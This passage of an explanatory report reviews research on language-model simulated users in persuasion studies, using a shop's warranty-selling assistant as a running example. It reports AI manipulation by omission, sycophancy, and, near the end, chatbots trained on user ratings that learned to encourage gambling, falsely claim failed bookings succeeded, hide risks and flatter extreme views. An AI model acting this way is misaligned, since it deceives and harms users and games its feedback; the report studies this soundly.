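Simulated people also tend to be too alike. In the news experiment, GPT-3's ratings varied about half as much between participants as people's did, even though its ratings of individual statements in the repetition experiment were more erratic. This difference doesn't show in the average agreement with the news story, which was 5.28 for GPT-3 and 5.11 for people. But if the ratings followed a bell curve, about 21 percent of people and only 4 percent of simulated participants would fall below the midpoint of the scale.

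Written reasoning can remove the variety that remains in a model's answers. Liu, Geng and colleagues tested some of their models on 1,000 gambles, using settings that normally produce varied answers, and the models gave the same answer every time after reasoning. Mooney and colleagues cite earlier studies in which simulated survey respondents matched average human opinion but varied much less than people do, and in which models flattened the differences within identity groups. They also cite a study that reproduced individuals closely, but it built each simulated person from a two-hour interview.

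Centaur did better on one measure. In a task that distinguishes people who repeat whatever was last rewarded from people who plan ahead, its simulated participants included both types and mixtures of the two. Binz and colleagues took this as evidence that Centaur reproduces a population and not just its average member. A shop's simulated customers would need the same range, from those who ignore a remark about broken screens to those it frightens into buying, because the assistant could manipulate a small group while barely changing the average.

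## Whether simulated users are persuaded by what persuades people

A shop can measure persuasion by counting the customers who change their minds. Suppose 10 of every 100 customers add the warranty after reading a plain price list and 20 do so after the sales talk. A simulation in which the figures are 30 and 60 ranks the two messages correctly but overstates the effect of the sales talk threefold, with 30 extra buyers instead of 10. Another simulation might match the shop's figures but have the sales talk persuade people like Ruth, when in the shop it persuades people like Daniel.

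A simulated user can match people in the average effect of a message, in how messages rank by persuasiveness, or in which individuals are persuaded. A developer choosing between two versions of an assistant needs only the ranking to be accurate. A manipulation penalty also needs an accurate average effect, because its size is proportional to the shift that the message causes. A definition that treats individual users differently needs accurate predictions of which individuals are persuaded, and researchers have tested this kind of accuracy least.

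### Simulated people move too far

Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, tested chatbots that encourage environmentally friendly behaviour. They recruited American adults and built a simulated double of each one from that person's demographic details and other traits. They also generated invented personas from lists of jobs, hobbies and climate opinions. Participants either read a fixed text or chatted for five rounds with a chatbot, which in some cases asked about their lives and adapted to the answers. The messages asked people to picture their future selves, appealed to their morals, suggested concrete actions or used an approach generated by the language model.

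The abstract gives a total of 3,200 participants but lists three groups of 1,200, which add up to 3,600. After excluding people who failed an attention check or gave incomplete data, the researchers had 1,129 people, 1,129 doubles and 1,200 invented personas, or 3,458 in all. The abstract's total is probably a mistake, and it does not affect the comparison between the groups.

| Change after the message (scale from 0 to 1) | Real people | Their simulated doubles | Invented personas |
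|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policy | +0.014 | +0.050 | +0.101 |
| Intention to act | +0.007 | +0.107 | +0.187 |
| Sustainable consumption | +0.017 | +0.139 | +0.246 |
| Reported use of single-use plastic | +0.001 | −0.209 | −0.166 |

Doudkin and colleagues use the term "synthetic persuasion paradox" for this pattern, in which chatbots clearly persuade simulated participants but barely persuade people. The simulated participants shifted about three and a half times as far as people on climate policy and about sixteen times as far on intentions. The result for plastic is stranger because the question concerns people's existing habits, which a short chat cannot have changed. Doudkin and colleagues suspect that the simulated participants lean towards socially desirable answers.

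The doubles were closer to people than the invented personas were on the first three measures in the table, but not on plastic use. They were further from people than the personas were in how often they chose sustainable products and shared the message they had seen. Real details about a person seem to help on only some measures. The analysis compares only group averages, so it does not show whether a double's answers changed when the person it was based on changed their mind.

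The experiment gives only weak evidence about whether invented personas rank messages as people do. Across the four strategies, the average results for people and for personas were often negatively correlated, for example −0.89 for belief in climate change. But a correlation across four points must reach about 0.95 in absolute value to be statistically significant, and the strategies hardly differed in their effect on people, so there was almost no human ranking to reproduce.

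Doudkin and colleagues first tried seven persuasion strategies on 15,000 simulated participants and kept the four that did best. When they tested those four on people, almost none had a significant effect. They did not test the other three on people, so one of those might have worked.

People's beliefs hardly moved on this topic, whereas in the everyday-advice conversations of *The Hidden Puppet Master* they moved by about 16 points out of 100, counting moves in both directions. A simulated user whose beliefs moved by 10 to 20 points on every topic would look realistic in those conversations but far too gullible on this topic. To show that a simulated user's beliefs move by the right amount on average, a developer would need to test it on messages that fail to persuade people as well as messages that succeed.

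Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues (2026), in *Green Bots versus Red Bots*, found the same exaggeration in political persuasion. They ran 1,080 structured dialogues between simulated people who varied in the "Big Five" personality traits, such as openness and agreeableness. The effects of different kinds of rhetoric followed the patterns that theory predicts, but beliefs shifted more than in human baselines. Agreement with theory is weaker evidence than agreement with people, since the theory was probably in the model's training data. Al Ali and colleagues suggest that training a model to be engaging makes it too responsive to play a person realistically.

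They also compared simulated political personas with data from real people. The personas had the right broad party leanings, but their opinions were stereotyped and varied too little within each group, as GPT-3's ratings of the news story had.

Differences between simulated groups can reflect stereotypes. *Persuasion at Play* (2026) reports that simulated people with different demographic profiles differed by up to 15 percentage points in how correctly they judged misinformation. To show that these differences are realistic, researchers would have to find similar gaps between the corresponding groups of real people.

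### Replies that did and did not change a mind

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster marks it with a delta, so the forum records which argument persuaded which person. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses 3,016 pairs of replies from discussions of 2,262 posts. In each pair, one reply had earned a delta and the other, picked at random from the same discussion, had not. The dataset excludes deltas that posters awarded only after further exchanges, so each label concerns a single message.

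They tested eight language models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5. Each model received the post as if it had written it, read one reply and answered whether the reply had changed its view. Chen and colleagues measured how well the answers matched the posters' with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which model and poster agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected from guessing. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Exactly half of these replies had succeeded, so $p_e$ is 0.5 however often a model answers yes. GPT-5.5 agreed with posters in 58.9 percent of cases, which gives the highest kappa, (0.589 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.178. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest, 0.079, with agreement in about 54 percent of cases.

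Models with similar scores made opposite mistakes. The published error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 84 percent of the replies that had persuaded the poster and 75 percent of those that had not, while GLM-4.7 accepted 38 and 27 percent. As simulated users, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would be far too easy to persuade and GLM-4.7 too hard, and neither matched the posters in telling good arguments from bad ones.

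Some of this disagreement would arise with any simulated user. The models had only the post to go on, and a human stranger would also often guess wrong from it. A reply without a delta may also have started an exchange that persuaded the poster later. Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people predict the deltas, so nobody knows how far 0.178 is from the best achievable score.

Any two of the models agreed with each other better than any of them agreed with the posters, with kappas from 0.190 to 0.548. The models therefore seem to judge persuasiveness similarly to each other and differently from people. A developer who checks one simulated user against another could find that they agree and still be wrong about what persuades customers.

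Chen and colleagues related the outcomes to features of the text. Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both people and models. Replies that brought in new vocabulary were more persuasive to people but less persuasive to models, which were more often persuaded by replies that stayed close to the original post. Confident words such as "certainly" helped slightly with people and had no clear effect on models. The abstract also reports that surface formatting is more persuasive to models, but the evidence is weak, because formatting had almost the same estimated effect on people as on models, and the human result narrowly missed statistical significance.

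Chen and colleagues also used a language model to label each reply's appeals to argument, emotion and credibility. Credibility here means personal experience, expertise or a reference to an authority.

| Appeals in the reply | Replies that persuaded the poster (%) | Replies that persuaded the models, on average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion only | 41.7 | 24.3 |
| Credibility only | 30.8 | 29.7 |
| Emotion and credibility | 42.9 | 49.1 |
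| Argument, emotion and credibility | 57.1 | 65.9 |

Models gave too little weight to emotion on its own and too much to credibility when it accompanied other appeals. Only about 60 replies, or 1 percent of the sample, were purely emotional, so the largest gap in the table is based on the least data. The finding about credibility is better supported, because about 900 replies combined all three appeals. The pattern may also depend on the setting. In Google DeepMind's experiments, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change among people.

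If the gap for emotion is real, a manipulation penalty would miss a remark about broken screens that worries the real Daniel but not the simulated one. It might also wrongly penalize a plain statement that the shop's technicians recommend the warranty.

In a further test, the models read the same exchanges as outside observers and predicted whether the poster had changed their mind. All eight predicted persuasion less often than they had reported it when playing the poster. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80 percent of replies as the poster but predicted success for about 20 percent as an observer, and its error rate was almost the same in both roles (45.6 and 46.8 percent). People tend to show the opposite pattern, thinking that persuasive messages influence others more than themselves.

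Chen and colleagues connect the change to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever is addressing them. Only a model playing the poster, not one playing the observer, faces the challenger directly. The observers' sensitivity to most features of the text was also closer to people's. A designer might therefore prefer to ask a model what Daniel would do instead of telling it to be Daniel, but the simulated customer would then tend to be too resistant instead of too compliant.

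The study tests the models on individual cases and uses text features to test them on which kinds of message work. It cannot show the average effect because the researchers fixed the human success rate at one half when they built the sample.

### A target that only reasons

Another way to avoid the quirks of language models is to make the target a program that reasons by fixed rules. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* to study whether a persuader can plan around what another person knows and wants. Their results also show what a purely rational user model leaves out.

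In the game, the persuader wants the target to choose one of three policy proposals, A. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI systems, the speed of development and public trust. The target values these differently from the persuader and does not know four of the nine effects. At the start the target prefers C, and with complete information it would prefer B. It prefers A only if it learns two particular effects of the four and not the other two. A persuader can therefore win without saying anything false, by leaving facts out, as the warranty assistant did when it mentioned the price of a screen but not how rarely screens break.

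The rational target was a bot that changed its choice only when new information made another proposal better by its own values. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered no information. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 excelled as a persuader when it could see the bot's knowledge and values. When o3 had to ask about them, it did no better than chance. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions.

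Moore and colleagues then replaced the bot with people. In one experiment the people played a role with assigned values, and in another they kept their own beliefs. o3 outperformed human persuaders in both experiments, although the difference was significant only when o3 had information about the target. A developer who had tested o3 only on the bot, and had not given it that information, would have concluded that it could not persuade anyone.

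Moore and colleagues attribute some of o3's success to people's susceptibility to rhetoric, to which the bot was immune by design. They also mention that people are cooperative. A person may volunteer information that the bot would reveal only when asked, which makes persuasion easier even without rhetoric. The experiments compare persuaders rather than individual messages, and no language model played the target. They still give a reason not to use a perfectly rational customer to rank shop assistants, since such a customer could give a low score to the one people find most persuasive.

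### Simulated players that help predict real ones

Other results are more favourable. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether models could predict the responses to messages from brands. When comparing two messages, GPT-4o was right 57 percent of the time, or 62 percent after seeing ten examples, against 50 percent for guessing. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained for such tasks reached 78 percent, and 76 percent for brands it had not seen in training. So general models are weak at predicting which message works better, but training can improve them a great deal.

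*Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) tests whether simulated people can provide useful training data. In its game, a travel agent, played by a simple program, has seven reviews of a hotel and shows the player one. The player decides whether to go, earning a point for going to a good hotel or avoiding a bad one. The agent earns a point whenever the player goes. The pair play ten rounds, so the player can learn whether to trust the agent. A "greedy" agent always shows the best review, while an honest one shows the best review of a good hotel and the worst review of a bad one.

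The researchers already had 71,579 decisions by 210 people who had played against six such agents. They had five language models play the same game thousands of times with simple personas, such as an optimist or someone who cares about the price. They then trained small prediction models on either the human games or the simulated ones, and tested them all on the choices of 100 people whose games they had left out of training.

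| Training data for the prediction model | Correct predictions of people's choices (%) |
|---|---|
| Games by 110 people | between 77 and 78 |
| Games by 4,096 players simulated with Qwen-2-72B | 79.1 |
| Both | 79.5 |
| Games by players simulated with Llama-3-8B after training on the 110 people | 80.1 |

The margins are small, and Shapira and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy mainly to the number of players, 4,096 simulated against 110 human, though they note that simulated players are also much cheaper. The choice of language model matters too. In a cruder simulation, a language model estimated each review's score and the player went to the hotel if the estimate was high enough, with no memory of earlier rounds. This gave 76.6 percent accuracy, better than the results from three of the five language models.

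Prediction models trained only on simulated games were less well calibrated than those trained on human games. A model is well calibrated if, for example, people go to the hotel in about 80 percent of the cases to which it gives a probability of 80 percent. Adding the human games to those simulated with the retrained Llama reduced the calibration error from 0.15 to 0.08. Calibration matters more for a manipulation penalty than for this game, because an induced shift is a difference between two probabilities. A model could predict most choices correctly and still give the wrong size for the shift.

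The game also offers some evidence on ranking. Of the six agents, the greedy one got the most visits from both people and simulated players. A developer using simulation to find the agent that most exploits its customers would have picked the right one. Greedy agents may be an easy case, though, because always showing the best review is an obvious way to attract visits.

Shapira and colleagues found a similar benefit in a different set of games, in which the sellers were language models that wrote their own messages. Predictors trained on 1,024 games between language models predicted human buyers better than predictors trained on 72 games with human buyers, provided that the predictor could see at least four earlier rounds.

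As in the tests of Centaur, the prediction model was given each person's real earlier rounds before it predicted the next one, and much of its information about that person came from those rounds. Its predictions of particular people's choices are therefore weaker evidence of fidelity to individuals than they might seem.

### Choosing a hotel and changing an opinion

The hotel game and the climate experiment seem to support opposite conclusions about simulated users, probably in large part because the tasks differ. Every round of the game has a right answer, the players know to look for it, and they can see from the result whether the agent misled them. A language model that simply tries to score points will therefore often choose as people do. Opinions about climate policy are not scored, and participants see no result at the end of the conversation.

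People also start the game with no opinion about the hotel to defend. In the climate experiment, people's earlier attitudes predicted their later ones almost completely, and a single chat added very little. Simulated participants held to their earlier attitudes much less. The game also records only whether a player goes or stays, so a simulation that is somewhat too easily persuaded may still get most choices right. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same fault directly makes the measured shift too large.

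The warranty sale falls between these cases. Daniel makes a yes-or-no choice with money at stake, as in the game, but he already has a view about warranties and won't learn for years, if ever, whether he chose well. He also has no record of the assistant's earlier advice. Such a record mattered in the hotel game, where data from simulated players became less useful for predicting people when Shapira and colleagues let those players see only the last round or two.

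## How simulated users revise beliefs over several turns

Suppose Daniel initially thinks there is a 0.30 chance that the warranty is worth buying. His estimate jumps to 0.70 after the assistant's first message and settles at 0.55 by the fourth. Surveys before and after the conversation would show a rise of 0.25, but if the assistant had asked him to buy right after its first message, his estimate would have been 0.70. A simulated Daniel whose estimate rose evenly from 0.30 to 0.55 would match both surveys but make the early request look much less effective than it is.

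Most persuasion studies measure beliefs only before and after a conversation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) presents PersuasionTrace, a framework that also records the beliefs of people or simulated users after every message.

### Beliefs after every message

Participants in the United States each completed one round of a survey, a conversation with GPT-5 and a second survey. They rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 at the start, after each of GPT-5's messages and at the end. GPT-5 argued for the claim if the first rating was 50 or lower and against it otherwise. Its instructions limited it to short messages and allowed it to lie.

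In 106 of the 255 completed rounds, people discussed a decision in their own lives, such as whether to leave a stressful job. Another 84 people discussed one fixed claim and also rated several related beliefs, while 32 discussed general claims in writing and 24 did so aloud. The remaining nine rated their claim while chatting about something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. They provide a baseline, because ratings may drift just from answering the same question repeatedly. The personal, written and spoken conversations all moved people significantly further than this baseline, although nine people is a very small sample.

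The two patterns of belief change come from a clustering algorithm that sorted the 84 rounds on the fixed claim, "Social media are making people stupid," into two groups. In one group, 44 people barely moved, ending on average 4 points closer to GPT-5's side. The other 40 moved 44 points on average, with most of the change early on and a partial return afterwards. The average over all 84 people was about 23 points, which is not typical of either group.

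The algorithm had to produce two groups, even if people were spread evenly between stubborn and persuadable. Moore and colleagues say that the split largely reflects how far people moved overall, and that they need more data to distinguish subtler differences in the paths. The evidence that some people move far and others hardly move is therefore stronger than the evidence for the drift back.

People who started with stronger agreement were more likely to be in the group that moved far. This may be partly because most participants began by agreeing with the claim, and someone who starts at 95 can fall much further than someone who starts at 55. Emotional messages had a barely significant association with large shifts, and there was no such link in the 32 written rounds on general claims. In those rounds, people moved less when GPT-5 built up its own credibility, and the same was true in 750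 debates from an earlier study.

### A target with linked beliefs

PersuasionTrace stores its simulated user's beliefs in a Bayesian network outside the language model. The network for the social media claim contains the claim and four related beliefs, such as that constant use of algorithmic feeds shortens people's attention spans. Links between them record how much believing one statement raises or lowers the probability of another.

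To build each network, one language model proposed four beliefs and the links between them. A second model then assigned a probability to every combination of true and false answers, as if completing a survey for "one randomly selected adult American". The researchers fitted the network's probabilities to these answers and removed links that had almost no effect or an inconsistent one. They built 27 networks, with an average of 3.45 related beliefs. They used no human answers to set the probabilities, so the networks represent a language model's estimate of which beliefs go together in people's minds.

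Each simulated target starts with a belief drawn from a chosen range, such as 0.10 to 0.35, and is sensitive to only one kind of appeal: logic, emotion or the speaker's authority. It then handles every message in three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into at most five claims. For each one, it scores how far the claim supports the persuader's goal, which beliefs it concerns and how relevant it is to them, and how much it relies on each kind of appeal.
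2. A program updates the probabilities in the network by a fixed rule.
3. A language model writes the target's reply, using the new probabilities, the conversation so far and the list of claims.

The rule in the second step starts with two quantities for claim $a$ and belief $n$:

$$f_{a,n} = \frac{\phi_a}{3}\, r_{a,n}, \qquad u_a = 2\,(p_a - 0.5)$$

Here $r_{a,n}$ is the claim's relevance to the belief, from 0 to 1, and $p_a$ is its support for the persuader's goal, where 0.5 is neutral. The force $\phi_a$ depends on how well the claim's kind of appeal suits the target. Moore and colleagues give no formula for it, but the division by 3 suggests that it adds up the three kinds of appeal and has a maximum of 3. The two quantities combine into a likelihood ratio, the factor by which the claim changes the odds of the belief:

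$$LR_{a,n} = \left(1 + f_{a,n}\,|u_a|\right)^{\operatorname{sgn}(u_a)}$$

The exponent is 1 for a claim that supports the persuader's goal, −1 for one that opposes it and 0 for a neutral one.

The program multiplies the probability of every network state in which the belief is true by this factor, then rescales all the probabilities so they add up to 1.

### One update in numbers

Daniel's network could contain just two statements, that his screen is likely to break and that the warranty is worth buying. Suppose he gives the first a probability of 0.20. If the screen is likely to break, he thinks there is a 0.70 chance that the warranty is worth buying, and otherwise a 0.20 chance. The probability he gives to the warranty being worth buying is therefore 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.30.

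The assistant now says that people think about warranties only after something breaks. Suppose the first step treats this as one claim about breakage, with relevance 0.9, support score 0.9 and force 1. Then $f$ is 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.3, $u$ is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the likelihood ratio is 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.24.

| Screen likely to break | Warranty worth buying | Before | After multiplying | After rescaling |
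|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.140 | 0.174 | 0.166 |
| Yes | No | 0.060 | 0.074 | 0.071 |
| No | Yes | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.153 |
| No | No | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.611 |

Daniel's belief that the screen will break rises from 0.20 to 0.24. His belief that the warranty is a good deal rises from 0.30 to 0.32, although the remark was not directly about that. In a sales talk with several claims in each message, many small changes like these would add up.

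The rule also limits how the simulated Daniel can revise his beliefs. If the force is never more than 3, a single claim can at most double the odds of a belief, which would raise his 0.20 to 0.33. Because the rule only multiplies, the order of the claims makes no difference, and an equally strong claim on the other side exactly undoes an earlier one. A persuader who keeps arguing for the same side therefore keeps pushing the network in the same direction. People partly drift back, but the simulated Daniel can do so only if the first step scores a later message as pointing the other way.

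Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the network omits many social and emotional influences, including trust in the speaker and threats to a person's identity. It also omits influence that doesn't depend on weighing an argument. The checkout deadline that rushed Daniel, for example, is hard to represent because it isn't evidence about breakage or value. The network can give an emotional claim more weight for an emotional target, but the influence still has to come through a claim. This gap matters for a definition of manipulation that includes bypassing a person's reasoning.

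### Tests against two plain language models

Moore and colleagues compared the network with two simpler targets. The first was a language model told to reply as the participant and then report its current agreement with the claim. The second also received the related statements from the network and reported its belief in each. Both started with the same belief as the network, but neither had a persona or any training on human conversations.

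| Measure | Network | Plain model | Plain model with related beliefs | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, by a language-model judge (0 to 100) | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
| Gap between arguing for and against a claim (0 to 1) | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 | – |
| Extra movement under a persuader who only repeats the claim | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 | – |
| Error when replaying conversations from people's starting beliefs | 0.1429 | 0.1454 | 0.1450 | 0.1507 |

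GPT-5.4 read each conversation with its belief ratings and scored how human the target seemed. The network's scores did not differ significantly from people's, and both plain models scored significantly lower. Similar scores do not show that the network behaves like people, because a judge can find two quite different paths of belief change equally plausible. Earlier experiments found that language models expect people to be more rational than they are, and a judge with that expectation would favour a target that updates by a tidy rule. Moore and colleagues report 50 rounds for each kind of target, but the group they name as the source of the human rounds contains only 32, so some rounds may have been counted more than once.

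The second test paired conversations in which GPT-5 argued for and against the same claim, with mirrored starting beliefs such as 0.01 and 0.99, and measured the gap between how far the belief moved in each. In one pair, about whether felons should regain the right to vote, the plain model with related beliefs moved from 0.01 to 0.93 when GPT-5 argued for the claim, but stayed at 0.99 when GPT-5 argued against it. The network had the smallest average gap, but a target that moves less overall will also tend to have a smaller gap. Nobody measured the gap in people, and some claims may really be easier to defend than to attack.

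In the third test, a "naive" persuader wrote the same sentence every turn, "This proposition is true" (or false), followed by the claim. The table shows how much further this persuader moved each target's belief than GPT-5 did. It moved the plain models further than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5 left the first plain model's belief at 0.03, while the naive persuader raised it to 0.92.

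The network's resistance is largely built in. In the first step, the language model has instructions to return an empty list if a message contains no arguments, and not to count mere assertions as logic. If there are no claims to process, the rule changes nothing. This is sensible, but the illusory truth effect suggests that people are not completely immune to repetition. Moore and colleagues did not try the naive persuader on people, so the right value for this test is unknown, though it is probably much closer to the network's than to that of the plain models.

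The replay test is the most direct comparison with individual people. Moore and colleagues started each simulated target with the beliefs of a participant who had discussed the social media claim, then compared the outcome with that of a person who had started from similar beliefs. The errors, averaged over three measures, were all about 14 points on a hundred-point scale, and the best and worst targets differed by only 0.0025. Moore and colleagues call the result a pilot signal.

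All three simulated targets had smaller errors than the human reference, which used one person's outcome to predict another's. A bland simulated user can achieve this without behaving like a person, because a guess near the middle of the range is, on average, at least as close to a given person's outcome as a randomly chosen person's outcome is. The replay also checks only final beliefs and total changes. People were asked for their beliefs after every message to show how those beliefs changed along the way, but only the language-model judge assessed this.

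### The ranking of persuaders depends on the target

The choice of target can also reverse a comparison between assistants. Moore and colleagues ran six persuaders against all three targets, with 405 conversations for each combination. Five were recent models from OpenAI, xAI, Google, Alibaba and Anthropic. The sixth was the naive persuader, which ranked second on the plain model, first on the plain model with related beliefs and last on the network. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less persuasive on the network than on the two plain models.

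A shop that screened its assistants with a plain simulated customer could therefore conclude that a chatbot repeating "This warranty is worth buying" was more dangerous than four of five leading models. If the shop also trained its assistant with that simulated customer, the assistant could learn to repeat itself.

The network almost certainly places the naive persuader more accurately, but it may not rank the other five correctly, because the researchers did not test all six on people. One reason for doubt is that the rational bot in the earlier policy game, which was also immune to empty rhetoric, underestimated how well o3 persuades people in some conditions. The network is less strict than that bot, since emotional and authoritative claims can move some of its targets, but it could still underestimate a persuader whose main strength is building rapport.

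### Many small changes and few large ones

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their opinion on three topics (a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs), showed them three Reddit comments on each and asked again. They compared each person with simulations by six language models, which used that person's age, education, personality, familiarity with the topic and first opinion. The experiment covers only one step of belief change, but simulations of longer debates repeat that step many times.

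Five of the six models showed no significant bias towards one side in their final opinions. Their errors for individuals were larger, between 0.64 and 0.90 points on a five-point scale. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average bias but the second-largest individual error, because its errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

The simulated participants changed their opinions more often than people did, but usually by a single point. When people changed their opinions, they tended to move further. Moore and colleagues found the same contrast in their longer conversations, where about half of the people hardly moved and the rest moved a long way. If almost every simulated user moves a little, a penalty based on them could use the right average shift but miss the customers whom the assistant moved furthest.

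The models also ranked the three comments by how convincing they were, and their rankings barely correlated with those of the people they were simulating. This fits the slight agreement that Chen and colleagues found between models and people on single replies. People also disagreed with each other about the comments, so a perfect match was never possible. But the models kept favouring the same comments whichever person they were simulating.

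The person's real first opinion was the most important information in the persona. When the models had to guess it from the other details, all six got the spread of opinions wrong, and their final opinions differed significantly from people's. Removing demographic and personality details had no consistent effect on accuracy. This suggests that a simulated Daniel would match the real Daniel better if told what he said about warranties before the conversation than if told that he is 34 and anxious.

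The wording of a question also affected some models more than people. Half the participants rated a statement in favour of a basic income and half rated one against it. People's support for the policy fell by similar amounts in the two groups, 0.43 and 0.36 points. Participants simulated by Gemini 3 Flash lowered their support by 0.54 points after seeing the favourable statement and by 0.05 after seeing the opposing one. Asking a simulated customer "Is the warranty worth buying?" instead of "Is the warranty a waste of money?" could therefore produce a different induced shift from the same sales talk.

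### Errors that build up over a conversation

Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which small errors in one round become the starting point of the next. They tested only one round, but Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected data over three in *DEBATE*. They put 2,832 people in the United States into groups of four and gave each group a controversial topic. The final data cover the 697 groups (2,788 people) in which everyone finished and gave valid answers. Over the three rounds, participants wrote short public posts and chatted for four minutes with each of the other members of their group in turn. They also reported a private opinion on a six-point scale before and after the discussion.

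The researchers then built a simulated double of each person from their demographic details, their first opinion and its justification, and their first post. In one test, the double saw the real conversation so far and predicted the next message. In the other, the doubles talked to each other and continued from their own earlier messages. Errors were consistently larger in the second test. Any simulated customer in a full conversation with an assistant also has to continue from its own earlier messages.

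The doubles also agreed with each other too quickly. The standard deviation of private opinions fell by 0.10 within human groups, but by 0.34 within groups played by the small model Llama-3.1-8B. People tended to move towards their discussion partner's position, and the doubles did so too strongly. One person began and ended the discussion certain that the major news organisations were doing a bad job, while their double had a "change of heart" and ended at the opposite end of the scale.

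Training the model on other groups' conversations reduced the change in private opinions to −0.06, which is closer to the human value but makes the doubles slightly too stubborn. The trained double of the person who distrusted the news stayed at the original position. The improvement also held for topics that were not in the training data and for two other small models, although errors in individual opinion changes remained. Unlike in a sales conversation, nobody in these group discussions had instructions to persuade, but the doubles show the same drift towards agreement that Mooney and colleagues found in simulated pairs. This drift would distort the measured shift in a shop.

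This makes it harder to interpret longer simulations that have no human conversations for comparison. *AI Psychosis* (2026) pairs chatbots with simulated users built from people's Reddit posts to track how delusion-related language develops over many turns. The researchers had no real chatbot conversations by the same people, so they checked whether the simulated users wrote like them. A match in style does not show that the real users' language would have changed in the same way during a conversation with a chatbot.

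Asking a model to state its belief in words is another source of error. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares models' belief changes with the changes Bayes' rule requires. The match got worse over long interactions, and in the early rounds models' stated beliefs fit the rule much less well than their internal beliefs did. If this also holds in sales conversations, some of the change in a plain simulated user's stated beliefs may come from how it reports them.

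### Update rules borrowed from psychology

Researchers can also give a language model an explicit rule for changing its mind. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, did this with several rules from psychology and economics, including one that the economist David Grether proposed:

$$\mu(\omega \mid s) \propto \pi(s \mid \omega)^{\beta}\, \mu_0(\omega)^{\alpha}$$

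Here $\mu_0(\omega)$ is the belief in state $\omega$ before the evidence $s$, and $\pi(s \mid \omega)$ is the probability of that evidence if $\omega$ is true. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both equal 1, this is Bayes' rule. Someone with $\beta$ below 1 reacts too little to evidence, and someone with $\beta$ above 1 reacts too much. Someone with $\alpha$ below 1 gives too little weight to their prior belief.

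Suppose Daniel puts the probability that the warranty is worth buying at 0.30, then hears a remark that is twice as likely if the warranty is worth buying as if it isn't. Bayes' rule takes him to 0.46. With $\beta$ at 0.5 he reaches only 0.38, and with $\beta$ at 2 he reaches 0.63. If he reacts normally to the remark but gives his earlier view half the usual weight ($\alpha$ at 0.5), he reaches 0.57. The same sales talk can therefore move customers who start with the same belief by very different amounts, and the designer can tell which setting caused the difference.

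Cheng and colleagues tested the rules on criminal trials from London's Old Bailey court. A model played the court and received the evidence over three rounds, sometimes with the strongest evidence for conviction first and sometimes last. Large models generally changed their behaviour in the direction the rule required, but small ones often did not. Reinforcement learning on the correct answers reduced the small models' errors by about a quarter, even with settings more extreme than those in training.

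Models told to follow Bayes' rule still convicted more often when the strongest evidence came first, although order shouldn't affect the result under that rule. Cheng and colleagues compare this to people who discount later evidence that contradicts their first impression. If shoppers do the same, a model with this flaw would resemble them more closely than the network in PersuasionTrace, whose calculations don't depend on order.

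A model told to follow a rule for updating beliefs still has to judge how strong each piece of evidence is. When told to use Bayes' rule and shown the strongest evidence first, Llama 3.3 70B convicted in 85 percent of cases after the first round, and DeepSeek-V3.1 convicted in 56 percent. PersuasionTrace has the same weakness, because a language model scores the relevance and support of every claim before the arithmetic begins.

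Cheng and colleagues also compared their method with real verdicts from 446 court sessions. They estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each session from the court's own verdicts and gave both numbers to the model. For the stronger models, this matched the verdicts about 5 to 9 percent better than telling the model to play a certain kind of person, though using the verdicts to estimate the numbers somewhat favours the rule. To do the same for Daniel, a shop would need a record of many of his earlier decisions and of what he had heard before each one.

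## Training with simulated users as the source of reward and penalty

A shop can use a simulated customer to evaluate its assistant or to train it. The simulated customer's errors matter more in training, because training reinforces whatever raises the assistant's score, including behavior that scores well only because of those errors. The simulated customer can supply the reward, by rating the assistant or buying something, or it can supply the beliefs from which a program calculates a manipulation penalty.

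### Learning from simulated ratings

Chatbot companies have an interest in training on users' ratings because users provide them for free. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot could learn from such ratings, using language models as the users in four settings.

| Setting | What users rate highly | What the assistant learned |
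|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk about a habit such as gambling or smoking | Support for the habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a flight, room, table or event, with a booking tool that fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something risky for the first time | The rest of the conversation, if they took the risk | To leave out the dangers |
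| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

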